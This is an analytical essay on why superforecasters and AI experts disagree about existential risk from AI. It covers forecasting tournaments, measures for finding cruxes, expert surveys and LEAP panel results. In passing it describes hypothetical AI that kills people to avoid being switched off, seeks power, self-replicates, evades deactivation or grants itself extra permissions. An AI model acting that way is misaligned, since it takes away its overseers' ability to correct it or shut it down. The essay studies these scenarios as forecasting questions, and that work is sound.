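Other participants felt that their opponents had not read them properly. Eve, a skeptic, posted an essay by Andrei Plakhov, who works on AI at the Russian company Yandex. The essay criticised a well-known thought experiment in which someone tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it kills everyone to get more material and to avoid being switched off. Plakhov argued that engineers would not build such a system, because they use regularisation, a technique that makes simple or modest solutions part of the goal. A real system, he said, would aim to make plenty of paper clips in a limited time with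 limited resources. It might steal or ignore safety rules, but ending the world would not help it reach its goal.

Wesley replied that most worried machine learning researchers did not hold the view Plakhov was attacking. He also linked to a paper which argues that many kinds of agents, including those with limited goals, have reasons to seek power. Eve accused him of "pattern-matching" and pointed out that the paper never mentioned regularisation. Wesley suspected that Eve had merely searched for the word, since the paper's results covered goals of the kind Plakhov described. After about three days, they calmed down and agreed to look for a more precise question.

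Both sides had some reason to feel misunderstood, but clearing up the misunderstanding would not have resolved their disagreement. Eve thought there was a fundamental difference between a system that breaks rules to reach a limited goal and one that destroys humanity. Wesley thought the same behaviour could destroy humanity if the system were powerful enough.

An exchange about whether an AI would kill 60% of people or nearly all of them was more successful, because it removed a real misunderstanding. Pascal assumed that an AI able to kill most of humanity would be clever enough to wait until it could kill everyone. Ike answered that such an AI would have little to fear from the survivors and no reason to spend energy hunting them down. Pascal then realised that he had been treating an AI's abilities and intentions as separate, while Ike expected an AI's wish to kill people to weaken as its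 power to do so grew. Kim agreed with Ike and added that weaker AIs would be the most likely to attempt extermination and would have a good chance of failing. The two sides still disagreed about what a powerful AI would want, but their disagreement was clearer.

### Do AI experts worry less because they know less?

Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, attributes more of the disagreement to misunderstanding. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academic researchers and 16% worked in industry. Another 9% worked on AI safety, most of them recruited through a fellowship in that field. People already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

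Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. About instrumental convergence, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Even for the alignment problem, the general problem of making AI pursue what people want, a third said the same.

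People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", versus 41% of those less familiar with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field concludes that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

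Familiarity with instrumental convergence explains only about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. Even if the correlation were entirely causal, a one standard deviation increase in familiarity would shift someone's answer by about a quarter of a point on the five-point agreement scale. The safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation, since they knew the terms best and were by far the most worried.

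Field's survey also included an experiment that tested whether learning about the arguments changes minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three passages were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the magazine article. The experiment was weak because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people continued after it, or about 22 for each passage.

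The survey and the 2023 study are compatible. People's views may change more when they first hear the arguments than when they study them further, and the skeptics in the 2023 study had heard them long before the project began. The survey and the study also measured different things. Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and someone with a forecast of 0.12% could agree with that too. Learning about AI safety might persuade people to take the subject seriously while hardly changing their estimate of the probability of extinction.

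Field's explanation could therefore be right about many machine learning researchers but wrong about the skeptics in the 2023 study, most of whom were superforecasters. To test it on machine learning researchers, someone would have to find a large number who do not know the arguments, choose half of them at random, and have that half spend several weeks reading and discussing them. If unfamiliarity keeps their estimates low, that half's estimates should rise well above the rest.

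## How can one measure whether a question is a crux?

Eight weeks of discussion changed the estimates in the 2023 study very little, so the organisers also looked for future events that might change them more. They and the participants came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. They turned the most promising into 33 quick questions, which took each participant about ten minutes, and four more detailed ones, which took about an hour. Rosenberg and colleagues then needed a way to rank the questions.

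For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the risk of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The risk after a "no" follows from these figures, because a person's present estimate has to be the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each answer is. If the present estimate is p, the chance of a "yes" is c, and the later estimates are p₁ after a "yes" and p₀ after a "no", then:

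p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens she would put the risk at 28%. That accounts for 9.8 of her 20 percentage points (35% of 28). The remaining 10.2 points have to come from the other 65% of cases, so if it doesn't happen, her estimate must be 15.7% (10.2 divided by 0.65).

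The simplest measure of a crux would be the average size of the change in a person's estimate. Alice's estimate has a 35% chance of rising by 8 points and a 65% chance of falling by 4.3, so on average it will move by 5.6 points. But a skeptic's estimate can hardly move in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%, so they used logarithms.

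### Value of information

Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to one question to improve their forecast on another. The measure of improvement is based on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In base 10, which fits the study's published figures, a forecaster who gave the outcome a 100% probability scores 0, one who gave it 10% scores −1, and one who gave it 1% scores −2.

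Alice does not know whether a catastrophe will happen, but she can work out the average penalty to expect if her 20% is right. This is the entropy of her estimate, a measure of how uncertain she is:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At 20% the entropy is 0.2173. It would be zero if she were certain, and it is highest, at 0.301, for an estimate of 50%. After a "yes" her entropy would rise to 0.2575, because 28% is closer to 50%, and after a "no" it would fall to 0.1887. The average of these, weighted by her 35% and 65%, is 0.2128. The value of information is the difference between her present entropy and this average:

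Value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] = 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045

Rosenberg and colleagues define the measure in a different but equivalent way, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the loss in average score to someone who holds one estimate when another is right. If the right estimate is a and the person holds b, it is:

D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

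If the answer is "yes", Alice would lose 0.0080 by staying at 20% when she should be at 28%. If it is "no", she would lose 0.0027 by staying there when she should be at 15.7%. The weighted average is again 0.0045.

To make such numbers easier to interpret, Rosenberg and colleagues compare them with the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. That knowledge would reduce Alice's entropy from 0.2173 to zero, so no question can be worth more than 0.2173 to her. Her question about self-copying AI is worth 2.1% of that maximum, even though the answer could move her estimate by eight points. The concerned group's best questions were worth about as much to its median member.

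Comparing with the maximum is necessary because people with low estimates have so little uncertainty to lose. The maximum is about 0.24 for someone at 25% and 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, roughly seventy times less. Moving from 15% to 18% has a divergence of 0.0015, almost nine times that of moving from 0.1% to 0.2%, so logarithms alone do not give the skeptics' small changes more weight. As a share of each person's maximum, however, the change from 0.1% to 0.2% is about six times as large as the change from 15% to 18%.

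### How far people can expect to move

The rule that present estimates are averages of later ones also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. The estimate after a "no" cannot be less than zero, so the estimate after a "yes" cannot be more than p divided by c, where p is the present estimate and c is the probability of a "yes". Someone whose present estimate is 0.1% and who thinks an event is 20% likely cannot coherently go above 0.5% if it happens.

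The same limit applies to everything a person might learn, taken together. The chance of ending up at or above some level is at most the person's present estimate divided by that level. For someone whose estimate is 0.1%, the chance of reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median, is therefore at most 1 in 200. Even a skeptic who is entirely open to argument has to be at least 99.5% confident of never reaching 20%.

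The limit is much looser in the other direction. Someone at 20% can coherently assign up to an 80% chance to later falling to the skeptics' 0.12%, because they already think there is an 80% chance that no catastrophe happens. So when the two sides expect to move closer together, most of the expected movement in percentage points has to come from the concerned side.

This limit applies to the skeptic who saw an even chance of raising a very low forecast within seven years. That expectation is coherent only if the raised forecast would average at most double the old one.

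The limit applies only to how much people expect their own views to change. Others may expect those views to change much more, because they think the event that would cause the change is more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated how informative each question would be to the skeptics if the concerned group were right about how likely the events were. For one question, about dangerous abilities in AI systems, the median value to the skeptics was about 120 times higher on this calculation than on their own forecasts. The researchers point out that a difference like this gives the two sides something to bet on.

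### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. Value of discrimination is the amount by which the answer to a question is likely to reduce the disagreement between them. To calculate it, Rosenberg and colleagues add two divergences. One is what the first person would gain by adopting the second person's estimate if the second is right, and the other is what the second would gain by adopting the first person's estimate if the first is right. For estimates a and b, the sum simplifies to:

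Disagreement = (a − b) × [log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b))]

The first part is the difference between the estimates, and the second is the logarithm of the ratio of their odds, so both absolute and relative differences count.

The study's main worked example concerns Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group. The question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation.

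| | Blake | Yael | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 0.493 |
| Risk after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 0.696 |
| Risk after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 0.401 |

Blake and Yael would disagree more after a "yes" and less after a "no", so the result depends on how likely a "yes" is, and they disagree about that too. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. At that probability, the expected disagreement is 0.466. The value of discrimination is the fall from the original 0.493, which is about 0.026, or 5.35%.

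Rosenberg and colleagues also state this result in percentage points, as a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48. They get 21.48 by reducing 22.7 by 5.35%. The weighted average of the actual gaps, about 30.3 points after a "yes" and 19.2 after a "no", is 21.67, a fall of about one point, or 4.6%. The logarithmic measure falls further because the ratio between Blake's and Yael's odds shrinks along with the gap after a "no", which is the more likely answer.

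The result depends heavily on the combined forecast of 22.17%. The expected disagreement stays almost exactly where it is, at 0.494, if Yael's 31.5% is right, but falls by almost 10% if Blake's 15% is right. Yael's present estimate already includes a 31.5% chance of bad news, so Yael has no reason to expect it to fall on average. Blake thinks bad news is less likely, so Blake expects Yael to become less worried.

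This is true of convergent cruxes in general. On this measure, learning whether an event happened can reduce two people's expected disagreement only if they disagree about how likely it is. Ada and Ben, the invented forecasters, are the ideal case because they disagreed only about whether AI would write code that improves itself, so learning the answer would remove all of their disagreement. Yet Ada would learn only about a tenth as much from that answer as from knowing whether a catastrophe was coming, because she would probably end up putting the chance of one at 30%, which is still quite unsure.

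A question with a negative value of discrimination is a divergent crux. One example asked whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. Riley, from the concerned group, started with a risk estimate of 30%, which would fall to 15% after a "yes" and rise to 33.8% after a "no". Claire, a skeptic, would not change her estimate either way. Riley gave a "yes" a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, which combine to about 5%. A "no" is therefore likely and would make Riley more worried, so the expected disagreement grows by 10.3%.

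This calculation used a starting estimate of 0.0000001% for Claire, which was a typing error for 0.0001%. The two estimates are practically the same in percentage points, but correcting the error cuts the expected increase in disagreement by about a third, from 0.27 to 0.18. As a share of the pair's original disagreement, the increase hardly changes, from 10.3% to 10.8%. This share is therefore more trustworthy than the raw value when some participants give extremely low forecasts.

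### What the measures leave out

Both measures give low scores to red flags, alarming events that hardly anyone expects. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but gave this only a 1 in 400 chance of happening. A low score makes sense if the aim is to explain why people disagree today. Someone deciding which warning signs to watch for should care more about how much each event would change people's estimates.

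An event can also score zero because its effects cancel out. Riley thought a "yes" on the METR question would make an adequate political response more likely but would also mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner, and did not know how the two would balance.

Combinations of events cause a similar problem. Suppose someone's estimate of the risk is 20% without a law restricting AI, wherever the leading companies are based. With the law, it is 10% if the companies stay in the country and 30% if they move abroad. If staying and moving are equally likely, learning whether the law passes has no value of information by itself. But once the person knew where the companies were, learning this would matter a great deal. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations, so their scores cannot reveal effects like this.

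The scores also don't show what participants thought an event would cause. Someone might believe that strict regulation reduces the risk and still estimate that the risk would be higher if it passed, because governments would probably pass it only after something alarming had happened. Participants' written reasons suggest that most of them considered everything they could infer from an event, including why it had happened.

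Two people may also interpret the same question differently. Asked whether an AI will resist shutdown, a worried person may picture one that defies a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture one whose behavior only technically counts as resistance. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, which describes the 2023 study's approach, observes that people who disagree often see the world differently. Their answers to a shared list of questions may not reveal these differences.

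With only eleven people in each group, the rankings depend partly on chance. To find out how much, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of eleven from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and ranked the questions again each time. A few of the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. The skeptics' ranking was mostly noise below the first few places.

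### Finding cruxes through interviews

In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for cruxes by interviewing people one at a time. A conditional tree is a diagram that shows how much possible events would each raise or lower the probability of an outcome, in this case AI causing human extinction by 2100. The interviewers spent about an hour with each of 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person to estimate the risk and then to name events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would change the estimate considerably. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most informative questions.

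The team wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters, who had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each. They later spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 of these questions and ten others popular on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Survey software checked whether their answers were coherent. For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 0.1%, gives an event a 20% chance, and would raise their risk estimate to 1% if it happened. These answers break the limit on expected changes, because the person's estimate if the event didn't happen would have to be negative.

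Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in forty. The best interview question, about AI causing many deaths by 2050 without an effective response, scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

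This comparison is biased towards the interview questions, because the team had screened them for informativeness, partly with the same eight forecasters, but had chosen the others for their popularity. It shows that interviews followed by screening can find better cruxes than popularity does, but not how much of the improvement came from the interviews. The averages also depend on very few people. One forecaster's strong opinion helped raise the score of the top question for 2030, which was whether AI systems would be cutting many people off from things like their money, the vote or the internet. For every question, at least one person thought the answer would tell them little or nothing.

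The quick screening did not work well for experts either. Colleagues who knew the experts' views screened the questions for them, and the colleagues' scores were only weakly related to those the experts later gave. As a check, the team had included a question picked at random from those that both the superforecasters and the colleagues scored poorly. That question, about AI making purchases on its own, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

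McCaslin and colleagues also tried to measure joint effects by asking the superforecasters for separate estimates under all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. This quickly becomes impractical because every added question doubles the number of combinations, and the 33 quick questions from the 2023 study would have more than eight billion. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public question series, the Institute invited anyone to forecast extinction risk together with four of the most informative indicators, but paired the risk with only one indicator at a time.

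### Can forecasters tell in advance what their cruxes are?

The scores in both projects rely on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to the forecasters as the questions about 2030 resolve, to see whether their estimates change as predicted. Until someone does this, the scores measure what people think would persuade them, which may differ from what actually persuades them.

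Language models allow a faster test because they can make the same forecast many times. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) define a model's crux as a question that the model answers differently across repeated forecasts and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They asked models to name their cruxes in advance, then compared these with the disagreements they found by reading the forecasts in pairs.

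The researchers used 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts per game, and 15 events from Metaculus, with about thirty forecasts each. For the basketball games, the model that predicted the cruxes had read all the scouting reports on which the forecasts were based. The researchers took up to 25 predicted and 25 actual cruxes for each game or event and grouped those that were essentially the same question. They counted how many groups contained both kinds, then counted again after randomly shuffling the labels "predicted" and "actual". If models could foresee their cruxes, there should be at least as many mixed groups with the true labels as with the shuffled ones.

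Predicted and actual cruxes fell into the same groups much less often than they did after shuffling. For the basketball games, 13.4% of groups contained both kinds, compared with 39.2% after shuffling. For the Metaculus events, 39.9% did, compared with 70.9%. For example, before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about free throws, but one of the actual disagreements was about how many turnovers Iowa State had forced against an earlier opponent. Asking for more specific predictions narrowed the difference by about a third, and three other model families showed the same pattern. Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast were closer to the actual ones but still missed many of them.

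Reber and colleagues used small models for most of this work and used another model to match cruxes. For the Metaculus events, the model that predicted the cruxes did not have access to the search results used in the forecasts. They counted every crux equally, so they do not know whether the models missed the important cruxes or only minor ones. Weighting each crux by its value of information would show how important the missed cruxes were.

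The study gives a reason to compare the arguments opponents actually make, as Koçak and colleagues did with podcast interviews, as well as asking them what would change their minds. It does not show that people are equally bad at predicting their own cruxes, or that models would miss the cruxes in a human dispute.

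## Who forecast AI progress better, and has the record changed anyone's estimate of the risk?

Nobody has yet checked people's predictions about what would change their minds, but some of their predictions about the world can now be checked. By mid-2025, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

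Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The Institute calculated the probability that each group had given to the scores language models later reached on three standard tests. It did the same for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, where AI systems first performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

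| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on Massive Multitask Language Understanding | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The ratio of the experts' probability for each outcome to the superforecasters' measures how strongly that outcome favours the experts. The four ratios range from 2.2 to 3.7, and their product is about 65. Multiplying them would be right if the outcomes were independent, but the same improvements in language models contributed to all four. If the outcomes count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of about three. This is modest evidence, but much stronger than the evidence humanity's survival to 2100 would provide about the two groups' extinction forecasts.

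The finding that the two groups agreed about near-term AI also needs qualifying, because the experts gave two or three times as much probability as the other group to the high scores that models soon reached. Two forecasters can agree on the most likely score but disagree widely about the chance of a much higher one.

Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Direct air capture removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts' lead on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast change, which improves accuracy only in fields that move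 fast. This is tentative, because the two fields had different experts.

Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A skeptic can cite this as support for assuming by default that the world changes slowly. Someone worried about AI can reply that this assumption failed on the AI questions, which are the ones that matter for this dispute. Both are right about the record, but a handful of results from one field over three years cannot show how long AI will remain an exception.

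Combining many people's forecasts would have improved accuracy much more than picking the right group. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the difference between the best and worst groups. The medians still did not beat the rule that extrapolated the trend.

### Did the more accurate forecasters see more danger?

The Institute had hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose long-term estimates to believe. It compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of several risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

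In the tournament, people who were good at predicting other forecasters' answers gave lower estimates of the risk, but people who were good at predicting events did not. Predicting events is closer to the skill needed to forecast extinction, so this weakens the case for preferring the lower estimates on the grounds that better forecasters gave them.

The test could easily have missed a real relationship. The accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and someone might understand AI well but know little about the other topics. Scores based only on AI questions would be more relevant, but so few of those questions had resolved that each person's score would depend heavily on luck.

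### How the 2023 cruxes stand

The main cruxes from the 2023 study have a 2030 deadline, so conditions that haven't been met yet still could be. Whether a condition has been met can depend on a single word in the question.

The clearest case is a question that Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a pause in AI development. It required "enforced international agreements" to stop or pause research on AI capabilities for at least six months, and that has not happened. A company that suspends its own training runs does not count, however long it waits, and neither does a law in one country.

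Forecasters are unsure whether governments will take even much smaller steps. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel's median expert and median superforecaster in May and June 2026 both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute decided that this did not count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

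Another question, about shutting down an AI, is more open to argument. It was whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own AIs, which had cost at least $10 million, after it had displayed at least one instance of "power-seeking behavior". The attempt could be voluntary or compelled by a regulator. But the wording is "after", where most readers would expect "because". Suppose a model tries to give itself extra permissions in a laboratory test, and two years later its developer retires it to replace it with a better one. On a literal reading, the developer has met the condition, although nobody was alarmed.

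On a stricter reading, the behaviour must be the reason for the shutdown, so restrictions such as those on Anthropic's models would not be enough. The company had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which some LEAP forecasters took as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. But a model that doesn't seek power can still be dangerous because of what people might do with it, and a company can keep running a model it withholds from the public. The skeptics said that a "yes" would raise their median estimate from about 0.1% to 0.2%, though they were presumably imagining something like the stricter version.

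The question about autonomous replication is stricter. It requires METR or a similar organisation to conclude that leading models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR's time-horizon results instead measure the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR reported that a preview of Mythos could complete software tasks lasting 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. This result makes the three abilities more plausible but does not establish them, because a model could manage a three-hour programming task and still be unable to pay for a server or hide from people looking for it.

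People could accept the same finding about all three abilities and still disagree about whether it met the condition and whether it mattered. Tests usually take place in closed environments, so concluding anything about the wild means judging how far the results carry over. James, one of the skeptics, noted in 2023 that models might have the abilities "only barely", and that a "yes" would not require any AI to be loose or able to improve itself.

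Some of the other conditions could be met without changing anyone's estimate. One required at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models, in different domains, independently showing instrumental goals of the kind that the argument for AI risk predicts. Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show this, and Ume, from the concerned group, thought it would not be very difficult to demonstrate. Wesley complained that his answer depended almost entirely on who was judging. The median participant on each side said the outcome would not change their estimate of the risk.

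Original mathematics would also do little to narrow the gap, if the participants in the 2023 study predicted their own reactions correctly. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk hardly depended on whether AI solved novel mathematical problems, and the concerned group's was slightly lower if it did. The olympiad results do not show that AI can produce original mathematics, because the people who set the problems already know the solutions. The Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward, are a much harder test. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040.

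The skeptics' most informative crux was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. That question won't be resolved for another four years, but superforecasters have already changed some of their other views about AI.

### Earlier dates and larger effects

In the spring of 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Participants answered on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of inventions. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

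The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results for 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more. A change in who took part cannot explain this, since the same people answered both times.

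Most participants changed their forecasts only a little. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and among the rest, almost as many lowered their forecasts as raised them. Experts also still disagree considerably. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts across all the early LEAP questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

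Superforecasters now expect some advances sooner than experts do. The median superforecaster gave 2028 as the year when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, and the median expert gave 2030. Both groups expected that at the end of 2026 the longest tasks an AI could complete at that success rate would be ones that take a person about three and a half hours. The Mythos preview came close to that in early May, while the survey was still open.

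LEAP also asked about AGI, which it defined as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as they do. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel did agree by then, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

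These dates assume that AGI arrives at all, so they are earlier than the years when it becomes more likely than not. An expert who gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 50% chance of its arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all, thinks it only 40% likely by 2050. Based on the experts' median answers, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

The question also calls for a forecast of what the panel will think, which is not quite the same as forecasting what AI will do. After LEAP launched, a critic writing as titotal explained an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had presented an earlier question of this kind. The Institute then revised both its report and its post, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

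In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters expected an AI to pass a demanding Turing test 15 years later than experts did. They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while experts gave 9%. The questions and many of the forecasters have since changed, so the difference between the old and new dates doesn't measure how much forecasts shifted. But superforecasters as a group no longer stand out for expecting slower progress.

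AI researchers have also moved their AGI forecasts earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a median of 2061 from a survey published in 2018 and 2047 from a survey in 2023. It leaves open whether researchers responded to real progress or followed an old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. That tendency alone would have pushed the date later over time, but the date moved 14 years earlier. On the other hand, 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and LEAP's 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. Different people answered different questions in these two surveys, but the next few years will show whether the expected date gets closer or keeps moving later.

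None of these figures measures danger. The Technological Richter Scale counts good and bad effects alike, so a superforecaster could move from level 7 to level 8 because they now expect more cures for diseases. When LEAP asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected it to be positive.

### Has anyone asked about the risk again?

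LEAP returned to the risk itself in May and June 2026, but the published summary gives forecasts only of catastrophe, not of extinction, so it does not show whether superforecasters have moved from their 2022 median of 0.38% towards the 5% in the skeptics' crux. For catastrophe caused by AI, it gives only the experts' medians, which depend on how fast AI progresses before 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

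The definition of catastrophe was essentially the tournament's, so one can set the figures side by side.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Despite rapid AI progress, the LEAP experts' median for 2100 is below the figure from the 2022 tournament. The difference may reflect who answered, so it doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Many of the tournament's experts worked on existential risk or had links to effective altruism, while LEAP recruits scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry.

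The LEAP figures are more useful for estimating how much a change in timelines should change the risk. A hypothetical expert who accepts the median figures for 2100, treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities, and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely would put the overall risk of catastrophe at 3.6%. If a run of impressive results doubled the expert's probability of rapid progress to 40%, the risk would rise to 5.2%, an increase of less than half.

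The extinction forecasts from the tournament's superforecasters hint at something similar. Their median was about 1% on the assumption of AGI by 2070. If they still hold that view, becoming certain that AGI will arrive by then would not be enough to raise their median to the 5% in the crux. They would also have to change their minds about what AGI is likely to do.

Superforecasters expect AI to cause smaller-scale harm. Their median estimate of the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They disagreed about whether AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity, and some thought that earlier disasters would lead governments to act in time. The skeptics in 2023 had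 also assumed that people would respond to warnings.

Forecasters also disagreed about which disasters to blame on AI. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI. Those who gave a higher share argued that AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated dangers such as war and disease as largely separate. Two people with these views could expect the same disasters but give different figures for AI risk, because they mean different things by "caused by AI".

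### Should a better record earn trust about 2100?

Rosenberg and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how far anyone should trust a group's estimate for 2100 if that group turns out to be right about AI in 2030. A good record is at least some evidence of understanding. The case for AI risk begins with the claim that AI will become extremely capable, and people who expected the rapid progress of 2022 to 2025 have been more accurate on that part. Some forecasting skill can also last over long periods. Rosenberg and colleagues cite work by Philip Tetlock and others which found that, on some types of question, experts beat simple extrapolation from past rates even over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years.

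Being right about AI capability may not help resolve the parts of the risk argument that people disagree about. In the 2023 study, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median member of the concerned group gave 88%. A skeptic who already expects such systems can admit to having underestimated the speed of progress without changing their view of whether the systems would try to kill people or would succeed, because no test score bears directly on either question.

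The skeptics' successes are also hard to apply to existential risk. Someone who predicts every year that nothing terrible will happen will usually be right, and would have nearly the same record whether the yearly risk was one in a thousand or one in a million. Superforecasters have shown skill on much more varied questions, but very few concerned unprecedented events.

Some people would change their estimate of the risk only a little even if they trusted the short-run record completely. Suppose an outsider gives equal weight to the tournament's two medians for extinction by AI, 0.38% and the experts' 3%, and so starts at 1.7%. The AI results favour the experts by a factor of about three. If that advantage carried over fully to 2100, the experts would get three-quarters of the weight and the outsider's estimate would rise to 2.3%. Using the factor of 65, which treats the four results as independent,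 would raise it to just under 3%. The near-zero correlation between accuracy and risk estimates is a reason to make a smaller adjustment than either factor implies.

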